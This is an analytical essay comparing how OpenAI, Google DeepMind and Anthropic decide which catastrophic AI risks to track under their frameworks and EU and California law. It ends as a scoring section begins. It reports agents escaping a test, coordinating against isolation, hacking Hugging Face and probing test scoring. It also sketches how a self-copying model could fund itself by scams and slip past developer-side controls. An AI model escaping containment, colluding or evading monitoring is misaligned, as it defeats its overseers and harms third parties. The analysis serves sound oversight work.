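In 2023, a model only had to survive and replicate at a profit to meet OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication. OpenAI has since made the definition harder to meet by also requiring severe harm, and it demoted the risk in the same document.

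The last condition is the most restrictive. To copy itself, a model would normally have to break through the security on the developer's servers that hold its weights, and OpenAI tracks that as a cyber capability. The model also couldn't use biological or chemical weapons to cause the harm. If it improved itself along the way, that might count as AI self-improvement.

The remaining case is a model that gets its weights without hacking and does enormous damage by means OpenAI doesn't track. A model could get its weights this way if a careless employee left them unprotected, a thief set a stolen copy running, or the developer published them for anyone to download. OpenAI treats publishing weights as a change that can require new tests, but those tests cover only the Tracked Categories. They would not include replication, even though publishing the weights removes one of the main obstacles to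 it.

The second part is much harder. As an invented example, suppose each copy of a model rents a machine for $480 a day and takes $600 a day from people through scams. It saves $120 a day, so after 28 days it has $3,360, enough to pay a week's rent in advance for another copy. If every copy does the same, the number of copies doubles every 28 days.

| Time since the first copy | Copies | Money taken, at a yearly rate |
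|---|---|---|
| 6 months | About 90 | About $20 million |
| 1 year | About 8,000 | About $1.8 billion |
| 1½ years | About 770,000 | About $170 billion |

Even after a year and a half of undisturbed growth, the scams would still take in slightly less than $200 billion a year, a low reading of OpenAI's figure for severe harm. The model would by then be renting about 770,000 powerful machines, and banks, police and data centre owners would surely have noticed long before. The example also ignores rising rents and a shrinking supply of victims, which would slow the model further.

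A model that can replicate itself is far more dangerous if it can also attack power grids or help make a pathogen. But OpenAI's definition excludes these cases, which make up most of the scenarios in which replication would cause severe harm.

OpenAI presumably wanted to avoid counting the same danger twice. If a model can replicate only because it is an excellent hacker, the cyber threshold should already cover it, and a second category would add paperwork. This works well for a model clearly above the High cyber threshold, but badly for one slightly below it, which could take its own weights from a poorly protected server without being able to automate attacks on well-defended targets. Such a model's use of hacking may also disqualify it from the replication category, in which case neither category would cover it.

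That depends on what OpenAI means by "capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". If the phrase covers any hacking, almost no realistic escape qualifies. If it covers only hacking at the High level or above, the gap mostly closes. OpenAI doesn't say which it means.

### What the replication tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, released a set of replication tests called RepliBench in April 2025, the same month OpenAI demoted the risk. RepliBench divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, acquiring model weights, copying a model onto new computers, and keeping it running there. The researchers wrote 20 groups of tasks and tested five models on them.

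The best of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, and on nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent cloud computers and extract weights protected by simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

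Ten attempts is a generous allowance. If the attempts are independent, a model with only a 7% chance of success on each one will succeed at least once about half the time. Failed attempts have no consequences in a test, but in the real world a few failed attempts to take a company's model weights might set off an alarm.

AISI later reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. It cautioned that the tests were controlled and simplified, and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

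A model's success rate on separate tasks also isn't its chance of replicating, because it has to complete all the parts in order. With an independent 60% chance at each of the four parts, it would complete the whole sequence about 13% of the time. But if it could try ten times unnoticed, it would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether anyone would notice the attempts, which can't be determined by testing the model alone.

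The figures also predate the models of 2026, which would probably do better on the same tasks. The caveat about real conditions may also be out of date. AISI's simplified environments lacked the kind of security a large company has, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models got past such security at a real company.

### The Hugging Face incident

The models escaped during an internal test of their cyber abilities and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a summary of the report OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

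The models were working as agents, separate running copies that carry out tasks by themselves. METR investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to METR to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI took some time to realize what was happening. An internal service the agents had been using became unstable on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day. The attack on Hugging Face still took place, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

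The incident is good evidence for some of the abilities that replication requires. The agents got out of a closed environment, worked together without permission and entered another company's systems without a person directing the attack. It is poor evidence for the other abilities. In 日本時事新聞's summary, the models don't copy their own weights to outside machines, pay for computers or resist being switched off. OpenAI had started the 1,200 agents itself, so their number isn't evidence of replication.

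A model might try to escape for reasons other than survival, the motive people often imagine. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a model that attacked the platform while trying to complete a task, which fits METR's finding. An agent might copy itself for a similar reason, such as to finish its work sooner. A developer therefore can't rule out replication just by showing that its models have no wish to stay alive.

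In a smaller incident on 20 September, an agent in training found a way to send questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

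OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control acts on the system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include an off switch in a program. If the control fails, the research models stop too.

This safeguard is sensible, but it works only on models that OpenAI is running, which helps explain why replication deserves separate attention. A copy on someone else's computer would keep running, and OpenAI could do little beyond asking the owner to switch it off, if it could find the owner.

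### Whether replication now qualifies as a Tracked Category

OpenAI lists conversion to a Tracked Category as its potential response to replication, but does not say exactly what would trigger the conversion. This could reasonably mean that OpenAI would convert the category when a model has the ability as defined, or when the risk meets the five criteria for tracking.

On the first reading, the evidence falls well short. AISI tested the parts of replication in simplified settings, and no test or incident has come near severe harm by the means OpenAI's definition allows. The Hugging Face incident, the most serious known case of OpenAI's models getting loose, may not count at all because the agents used hacking. It would then be evidence about cyber attack but not about replication. This strange result reflects the definition's wording more than the size of the danger.

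On the second reading, replication does better.

- **Plausible.** Someone can describe a path from a self-copying model to severe harm, and OpenAI did so in outline in 2023.
- **Measurable.** AISI has tests that other developers can use or adapt. They measure ability in simplified conditions, but OpenAI accepts partial tests for biological weapons too.
- **Net new.** Computer worms have copied themselves for decades, and criminals ran large networks of hijacked computers well before 2021. But a worm can't earn its own rent, or work out a new plan when somebody blocks the old one.
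- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Replication is gradual, so the harm would have to be irremediable. It might be if copies were running in many countries, since people would have to find every one. A few copies on rented machines would be much easier to remove.
- **Severe.** This is the weakest criterion if the model may use only scams and similar crimes, as the figures above suggest. It is easy to satisfy if the model may also use the cyber abilities that OpenAI already considers capable of causing a catastrophe.

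Replication therefore fails mainly because OpenAI separated it from the abilities that would make it severe. In 2025, OpenAI gave a different reason, that the threat model was immature, but that reason is now weaker. OpenAI promised to review its research categories periodically, and such a review should consider evidence such as the events of July 2026.

OpenAI is also collecting more evidence of its own. Its November 2026 account of safety during training describes setting teams of its strongest models to try to escape from their environment, reach the internet and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The aim is to check its defences, but the results must also show how good the models are at escaping. OpenAI could publish a level of success at which it would restrict a model further. It has not done so yet, but it is rewriting the framework and could include one.

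Autonomous replication would fit under loss of control, which OpenAI's compliance framework already lists as one of four main kinds of risk.

### Mowshowitz's objection and the case for tracking what autonomy enables

Mowshowitz strongly disliked OpenAI's decision to move long-range autonomy and replication to the research list, though he could accept the same treatment of nuclear weapons. He agreed that the two autonomy risks were distinct threats, but thought it "very clearly not true" that they were too immature to track. Autonomy was improving rapidly, and he took the RepliBench results as a sign that models were close to replicating. He wanted both risks tracked at the top level.

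He was right about the speed, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company fifteen months later. But he may have overstated how close replication was, because the researchers saw no credible threat from the models they tested, and the clearest failures since then have been escapes rather than replication.

The best argument for tracking other risks instead is that autonomy is an ordinary product feature. Customers want a model that can rent a server, fix its own mistakes and work for days without help. A threshold for those skills would keep flagging useful products, and the developer would have to explain each time why they were harmless. Anthropic had roughly this experience when it decided that the abilities in its first threshold did not need stricter safeguards. On this view, the danger is in what a model does with its autonomy, so developers should track attacks,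 sabotage and runaway research, and treat autonomy as one of the things that make them possible.

This approach also covers the danger OpenAI faced in July. More than a year before the incident, OpenAI's High threshold for cyber attack already mentioned a model that works alone and gets past sandboxing and monitoring, but the containment and monitoring around a test failed. A separate replication threshold might not have helped, because OpenAI would have had to test for it in a similar environment, with a similar chance of escape.

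The weakness in this case is its assumption that the developer still controls the model. Classifiers that block dangerous requests, monitoring, limits on who may use the model and the 35-second stop all run on the developer's systems or depend on its control of access. The only safeguard an escaped copy keeps is the behaviour it learned in training, and anyone who holds the weights can train that out of it. Each of the other thresholds requires safeguards that replication could remove at once.

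For that reason, replication fits OpenAI's second reason for putting capabilities on its research list, which is that they could undermine the safeguards against other risks. OpenAI already attaches conditions to the Tracked Categories for two such capabilities. A model rated High in any category needs a report on misalignment safeguards if it has long-range autonomy, and if it tends to undermine safeguards, it needs ones that work despite that. OpenAI could add a similar condition for replication by requiring evidence that a model rated High for biological weapons or cyber attack can't copy itself out of OpenAI's control.

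That would answer most of Mowshowitz's concern without setting a threshold that every capable coding agent would meet. It would also be more useful than turning OpenAI's current category into a Tracked Category, which would cover little because it excludes hacking. It would still leave out models like the one in the example above, which spreads and defrauds people but has only modest ability in every tracked domain. The slow start of such a model gives banks and data centre owners a fair chance to stop it if someone is looking for it.

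## How far the law explains the differences

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic list different risks even though they have nearly the same legal duties. All three offer their models in the European Union and in California, which both now have rules that name particular severe AI risks. If a rule required a company to cover manipulation or nuclear weapons, that would explain its list more simply than its own criteria would. Some changes to the companies' frameworks came within months of new rules.

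### The four risks in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The experts whom the European Commission appointed to lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter named models from OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of models these duties cover.

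A company that signs must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University:

- CBRN threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The list is a minimum, because the company should also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. It has to estimate how likely and severe each risk is, decide whether the risk is acceptable and, if not, add safeguards and assess it again. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) adds that signatories must develop scenarios for every risk they identify.

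The Code covers persuasion, cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. It also covers autonomous replication, if a model that copies itself out of its developer's reach counts as a loss of control.

The Code's list is very close to OpenAI's original list from December 2023, which covered cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI had dropped or demoted parts of that list by the time the final Code came out. The lists may be similar partly because the companies influenced lawmakers. Anthropic says the principles behind the companies' voluntary frameworks helped to inform early AI policy.

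### California's narrower definition

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. These larger developers must publish a framework describing how they approach catastrophic risks and keep it up to date.

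California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model could contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition also lists the ways a model might contribute, which *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* sums up as help with CBRN weapons, crimes that a model commits autonomously, and loss of control. Cyberattacks come under autonomous crime, so the cyberattacks the law covers are mainly those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

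Persuasion is not on California's list. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says the law focuses on catastrophic risk rather than more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation or privacy. A campaign that talked parents out of vaccinating their children would not count as a catastrophic risk, even if thousands of children died. Some manipulation might still count as theft. A self-copying model that ran scams with nobody directing it might qualify, although it is doubtful that losses from thousands of small scams are a "single incident".

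California's threshold is much lower than OpenAI's. On a low reading, the Preparedness Framework requires about 2,000 deaths or grave injuries, or $200 billion in losses. That is 40 times California's figure of 50 people and 200 times its figure of $1 billion. The NotPetya cyberattack, which caused about $10 billion in damage, would easily pass California's test for damage. The Goiânia accident, which put about 20 people in hospital, would fall short, but a radiological attack a few times worse would qualify if a model had given enough help.

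California's low threshold helps explain why a company might cover radiological weapons for legal purposes but leave them out of its own framework. The danger they pose can be large enough to meet California's definition without meeting OpenAI's.

### How the dates line up

| Date | Rules | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Third draft of the EU Code | |
| 15 April 2025 | | OpenAI removes persuasion |
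| 10 July 2025 | Final EU Code | |
| 21 July 2025 | | Anthropic says it intends to sign; OpenAI has already committed |
| August 2025 | EU duties take effect on 2 August | Google is among the signatories |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation |
| December 2025 | | Anthropic publishes its compliance framework |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
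| February 2026 | | Anthropic drops nuclear and radiological weapons from its policy |
| May 2026 | | OpenAI publishes its compliance framework |

The March date is that of the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The position on 21 July comes from PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*, which also reports that Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties. The evidence for Google is thinner, because AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* lists it as a signatory as of August 2025 but does not give the day.

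OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework while the Code was still a draft, so it broke no duty under the Code. Within three months, it committed to the Code, which obliged it to assess the same risk. About ten months after committing, it dealt with that duty in a separate document instead of putting persuasion back in the framework.

OpenAI may have dropped persuasion in April because it already planned to handle that risk in a legal document, but it didn't give that as a reason.

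For Google, the timing fits a legal explanation well. It added manipulation about two months after the final Code, using the Code's term, "harmful manipulation", whereas OpenAI had called its old category persuasion. Google's framework already covered cyber attack, and in February 2025, while the Code was being drafted, Google had widened its biological domain to CBRN and added deceptive alignment. Adding manipulation gave the framework a counterpart for each of the Code's four risks.

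Some of the wording in version 3.1, from April 2026, is similar too. Google says it identifies risks by considering its models' "capabilities, propensities, and affordances" (affordances are the tools and access a model has), and the Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code lists the same three terms as sources of risk. Google also refers to "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", a phrase that appears almost word for word in the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with the Code. Google cites Anthropic's announcement of a compliance framework for SB 53 among the documents that informed its own framework.

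Still, a link between the Code and Google's manipulation threshold is an inference. When Google announced the threshold, it said it had based it on its own manipulation research, which might simply have been ready by September. The shared phrases come from a version seven months later, so they are better evidence that Google had the Code in mind when it revised the text than that the Code caused the original decision.

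### What OpenAI's compliance framework adds

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the same four risks as the Code and adopts figures close to California's for severe harm. It gives 50 fatalities as one example of what its definition includes, whereas the law also counts serious injuries. OpenAI's commitments vary a good deal from risk to risk.

OpenAI's compliance framework has three tiers for cyber attack. The second and third describe nearly the same abilities as the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, so the document adds little. It also leaves out the Preparedness Framework's strongest promise, to halt development of a model that reaches Critical. Instead, OpenAI can approve further development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and it must not release a model while that risk is unacceptable.

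On **nuclear and radiological weapons**, OpenAI repeats its explanation from April 2025 almost word for word. It promises more research on threat models and more discussion with national security experts. Both laws cover these weapons, but OpenAI still has not described a level of nuclear ability that would call for action.

**Autonomous replication** is covered somewhat better. In its highest tier for loss of control, OpenAI gives the example of a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which is close to the old concern. OpenAI uses this tier when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, whereas in the Preparedness Framework autonomous replication is only a subject for research. But the tier also describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can evade monitoring. A less capable model that had learned to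 copy itself and pay for its own computing would probably not reach it. OpenAI also calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's treatment of **harmful manipulation** is the least developed. The company says it currently estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, but is at an early stage with this one. Its warning closely follows Google's wording, and both companies say their approach is subject to further research and "may be substantially changed over time". OpenAI applies the warning to "this risk tier", though it has not set a tier for harmful manipulation.

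This seems hard to reconcile with CSET's account of the Code, which says a company must gauge how likely and how severe a risk is. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also recognize that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. OpenAI has not claimed to have ruled out manipulation. It could say in May 2026 that the science was young, but by then Google had published its tests for manipulation.

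OpenAI prefers to monitor for influence operations after release, but a company can do that and still estimate the risk beforehand.

The document also applies only to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models where the danger comes from a model getting around oversight. A research model that escaped from a test, as in July 2026, might fall under that exception, but an internal model that was merely very good at persuasion or nuclear engineering would not.

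### What Anthropic's compliance framework adds

Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for any of the four risks, so its *Frontier Compliance Framework* matters more. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the framework covered cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control, and used tiers to judge what its models could do. The announcement did not mention manipulation, but by 23 July 2026 the summary of safety practices on Anthropic's website listed harmful manipulation alongside these risks.

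Anthropic either added manipulation between the announcement and the later page, or left it out of the first summary. The announcement was about SB 53, which does not cover manipulation. The later page also describes the framework as serving "other regulatory requirements", and the EU Code is the obvious candidate. If Anthropic did add the risk, the law is by far the best explanation, because Anthropic revised its voluntary policy several times over the same months without adding a threshold for persuasion.

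The table sets the two laws beside the two compliance frameworks.

| Risk | EU Code | SB 53 | OpenAI's compliance framework | Anthropic's compliance framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Yes | Yes, mainly when the model acts without oversight | Three tiers | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | Named, but the top two tiers cover only chemical and biological threats | Yes |
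| Harmful manipulation | Yes | No | Named, with no tiers | Yes by July 2026 |
| Autonomous replication | As loss of control | As loss of control | Close to an example in the top tier for loss of control | As sabotage and loss of control |

Anthropic assesses cyber attack, nuclear weapons and manipulation under a separate published document, but its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for any of them. In that policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions elsewhere. The policy may have changed since version 3.4, because ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) lists a newer copy captured on 21 October 2026.

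### One document or two

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a voluntary framework and a legal one. Anthropic says it wants its voluntary policy to focus on its most central measures rather than grow with every new obligation. OpenAI wants the freedom in its Preparedness Framework to use its own definitions, go beyond the law and cover models regardless of how much computing power went into them.

Google appears to use a single framework for both purposes. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the AI governance research organization GovAI, tentatively welcomes this and says the other two companies did not need to separate theirs.

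OpenAI defines serious harm differently in two documents. The threshold is $1 billion in its compliance framework and, on a low reading, $200 billion in its Preparedness Framework. The risk of a model helping to cause a single $5 billion cyber attack would therefore be systemic under the first but too small to track under the second. Neither definition is wrong, but a reader who quotes "OpenAI's definition of severe harm" has to say which document it comes from.

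The split between two documents also affects how much legal force a promise has. OpenAI names the compliance framework as the document that SB 53 requires. Its promise to halt development of a Critical model is in the other document, so breaking that promise would probably not count as departing from its SB 53 framework. Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers can't quietly abandon their commitments, but a company with two documents chooses which commitments get that protection.

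There is still a case for keeping the voluntary document separate. If every promise might have legal consequences, a company could decide to promise less. A separate document lets the company publish a strict or experimental rule and change it if it doesn't work. Readers can also see what the company considers most important when the law doesn't decide for it. With a single document like Google's, they can't easily tell whether a risk is included because Google is worried about it or for legal reasons.

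Google's list may combine its own priorities with its legal duties, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leave some legal duties to other documents. Part of the difference over manipulation may therefore come from how the companies organize their documents. If OpenAI had merged its two documents in May 2026, harmful manipulation would be back in its main framework, though still without a threshold.

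### Where the legal explanation runs out

The law can explain why all three companies assess manipulation somewhere. It is a much weaker explanation for why Google gave manipulation a capability threshold, a recommended security level and a safety case. OpenAI thought it could meet the same Code with a paragraph and a promise to monitor. Either Google read the Code as far more demanding than OpenAI did, or it had reasons of its own.

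OpenAI and Google both listed cyber attack in their frameworks before the Code or SB 53 existed, so neither law put it there. The law may help explain why Anthropic leaves it out, since a company that has to cover a risk in its legal document has less need to repeat it in a voluntary one. Consistent with this, Anthropic asked lawmakers in June 2026 to cover offensive cyber operations in new rules, even though its own policy had no threshold for them.

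The law may also explain why Anthropic dropped nuclear weapons from its policy. Anthropic published a compliance framework that covered them in December 2025 and removed them from its policy two months later, perhaps because the framework already covered them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, suggest instead that Anthropic may have come to see nuclear and radiological risks as unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

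Anthropic's proposals to lawmakers support their reading. In 2025 it wanted federal rules to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. The priorities in its June 2026 proposal included biological weapons but not nuclear ones. If Anthropic had dropped nuclear weapons from its policy only because the law could deal with them better, it would have had good reason to keep asking lawmakers to cover them. A second document can't explain OpenAI's demotion of nuclear risk, which came 13 months before OpenAI published one.

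The companies' main frameworks differ from the law on replication. Both laws cover loss of control, but all three companies had dropped their replication thresholds before the final Code and SB 53, and none has restored one since.

Enforcement could still change how far the law explains the differences. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview, the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to a model or recalling it. If the Commission decides that monitoring for manipulation after release is not enough, OpenAI and Anthropic may need something like Google's threshold in their compliance frameworks, and Google's decision will look like early compliance. If the Commission accepts OpenAI's approach, Google will have done more than the law required.

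## Whether cost, measurement or business interest explains the differences

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic face nearly the same laws, so the law alone can't explain why they chose different risks. If anything, the law makes companies more alike. For example, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), another developer's policy that METR keeps on its website, covers the same four main risks as the EU's Code of Practice.

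The remaining explanations are that the companies differ in what they must do once they list a risk, which risks they can test for, what they sell, and whose framework they copied. Any of these is easy to fit to the facts afterwards. A fairer test is to work out which risks a company would list if the explanation were true and compare them with its actual list.

### What it costs to list a risk

If the burden of responding to a listed risk explains the differences, a company that might have to stop development should list fewer risks than one that only has to carry out a review.

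| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the strictest thresholds demand | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Safeguards, a safety case and an internal review before release | Mostly safety plans and public reports; delay only for automated AI research, and only under certain conditions |
| Cost of listing a risk | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
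| Thresholds among the four risks | 1 | 3 | 0 |

OpenAI and Google fit the prediction, but Anthropic doesn't, because it lists none of the four risks even though it has the least to lose from listing one.

The changes over time don't fit the cost explanation either. If cost had been decisive, OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists of risks should have grown when the companies loosened their rules. In April 2025 OpenAI relaxed its rules so that it could release models rated High with good enough safeguards, and it dropped persuasion from its list in the same document. Anthropic made its policy less binding in February 2026, and its list got shorter.

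OpenAI also kept cyber attack, which is probably its most expensive category, since a High rating there requires protections against misalignment as well as misuse. By 2026 the company was paying heavily for safety work:

- OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, Constantin reported in August. If that applied to a whole training budget, money for six runs would now pay for five.
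- Staff could not continue work that fell short of the new requirements. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said this would last "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.
- OpenAI's leaders acknowledged that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September had a competitive cost, as reported in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.
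- In November OpenAI wrote that its requirements were slowing releases, and that it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

These costs are poor evidence of why OpenAI tracks some risks and not others, because it would have incurred many of them anyway. After its models broke into Hugging Face, it had to fix its test environments whether or not it tracked cyberattacks as a risk. The costs also came more than a year after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks.

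Testing also takes money and time, and OpenAI's preference for automated tests puts persuasion at a disadvantage because persuasion tests need people. In April 2025, after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews, its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. If each of the roughly 10,000 participants in Google's studies had spent half an hour and earned £12 an hour, their pay would have come to about £60,000, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models. The delay is a more serious problem, because a company that releases a model every few weeks can't easily wait for a trial each time.

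Google is the most open about weighing costs, but in its framework it does so when deciding how well to protect a model, not when choosing which risks to list. When Google DeepMind (2025) added the manipulation threshold, it also said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. Listing a risk costs a company less when the definition is narrow, because fewer models will meet it. Cost therefore seems to influence how a company treats a listed risk more than whether it lists the risk.

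### Whether developers list what they can test

When OpenAI announced its 2025 changes, it described its Tracked Categories as areas where it has "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". If companies choose which risks to list based on whether they can test for them, each company would list a risk once it had reasonable tests for it, and not before.

| Risk | Tests available | What the companies did |
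|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | All three can test models on copies of real systems | OpenAI and Google list it; Anthropic does not |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | US government staff tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risk; OpenAI and Google used unclassified questions | Anthropic and OpenAI dropped their thresholds; Google kept its own |
| Persuasion | OpenAI's first framework called for ratings; larger trials and Google's published method came later | OpenAI dropped it in April 2025; Google added it that September |
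| Autonomous replication | All three first frameworks relied on tests; a UK government body released a fuller set in April 2025 | All three dropped their thresholds, and none has restored one |

Differences over nuclear weapons are the hardest to explain by measurement. Anthropic had the best access to tests but dropped the risk, while Google kept it with much weaker tests. Anthropic also kept its biological thresholds after finding that its tests no longer clearly showed how dangerous its models were.

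Google's decision on manipulation fits the measurement explanation better, because Google had developed new tests by the time it set the threshold. But listing a risk gives a company a reason to pay for tests of it. OpenAI had been tracking cyberattacks and biological weapons for sixteen months when it called its tests for them mature. Companies may therefore have tests for some risks because they listed those risks first. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, it lost one reason to develop better tests for it.

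### Business interest and politics

If commercial or political interests determine which risks a company covers, it is likely to leave out those closely related to its main products or to a political dispute, and keep those that have little to do with either.

The qualities that make a chatbot a better product, such as holding people's attention and winning their trust, could also make it more persuasive. By November 2026 at least eight US states were suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The states said the chatbot pretended to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model. The alleged harms are mostly to individuals and fall below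 the level the Preparedness Framework is meant for, but they show how hard it would be to restrict persuasion without restricting ChatGPT itself.

Political timing may also be relevant. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried about the latest draft of the EU Code, which had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary instead of mandatory. OpenAI dropped persuasion just when it looked as if the law might not require such tests. The final Code made testing for harmful manipulation compulsory again, and OpenAI included that risk in its compliance framework. This is consistent with a company that does little more than the law requires on this risk, but the timing could also be a coincidence.

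Google is the main counterexample to this explanation. Its parent company earns most of its money from advertising, so Google arguably had more reason than OpenAI to avoid a risk threshold for AI changing people's beliefs and behaviour. Yet Google added one five months after OpenAI dropped its own, under the same US government.

Business interest doesn't explain the treatment of cyber attack well either. All three companies sell models that write and repair software, and much of the same skill helps in breaking into it, yet OpenAI and Google list the risk. Business interest could also explain why OpenAI lists it, since the company can then sell a powerful security model to vetted customers while keeping it from everyone else. But if business interest can explain both listing a risk and leaving it out, it can't predict which a company will do.

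### What the critics said about motive

Several critics quoted by Goldman and Kahn thought competition was driving OpenAI's changes. Gary Marcus, who has criticized the company for years, said "competitive pressure—not safety" governed its decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the race to the bottom was speeding up. But both were responding to the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Of the critics in the article, only Oren Etzioni linked the change on persuasion to revenue, and he raised it as something one had to wonder about.

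Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, did not say why the company had dropped persuasion. He was glad overall that it had updated the framework, but he said it was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". His example was that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose).

Goldman and Kahn report no reply from OpenAI about its motives. The framework only partly addresses the charge about competition. In it, OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", but this promise covers safeguards, not which risks OpenAI tracks.

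California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI developer had identified.

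The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "based on information and belief", and no court has ruled on them. The allegations concern how OpenAI tested and monitored its models. OpenAI was tracking cyber attack as a risk when its models attacked Hugging Face. So even if the state is right, a culture of growth had not led OpenAI to drop that risk from its list, though it may have made the company careless about it.

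Business interest can also shape what people sincerely believe. In an essay quoted by the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argue that AI is safer when many people have it and society builds up its resilience. They compare this with making cars safer through better roads and seat belt laws. The idea suits a company that wants to sell its models widely, and it is close to OpenAI's stated reason for dropping persuasion, which was that the problem needs solutions across society. Altman and Pachocki may believe it completely, but outsiders can't tell how much the company's interests helped convince them.

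### Copying another company's framework

OpenAI says Meta's framework informed its five criteria "in part", but they resemble Meta's very closely. Meta's framework, from February 2025, required an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's main addition was that the risk must be measurable.

Meta covered only cyber attack and chemical and biological weapons. Ten weeks later, OpenAI had cut its own list to those two domains and AI self-improvement. Copying would be a simple explanation for why OpenAI dropped persuasion, nuclear weapons and replication, since OpenAI would not have had to reach a separate conclusion about each.

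However, OpenAI admits only to using the criteria, and it could have chosen them because they supported a list it already wanted. It also did not copy Meta entirely, since it kept self-improvement, which was not on Meta's list.

Google names OpenAI and Anthropic among its influences, but it kept manipulation and nuclear weapons among its risks even though neither company had a threshold for them by April 2026. Anthropic does not say that it modelled its choice of risks on another company's framework.

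### Scoring the twelve pairs

Four risks and three developers make twelve pairs, and in four of them the developer has a threshold for the risk in its main framework. Each explanation's score is the number of pairs for which it correctly predicts whether the developer has a threshold. A dash marks a pair for which the explanation makes no clear prediction.

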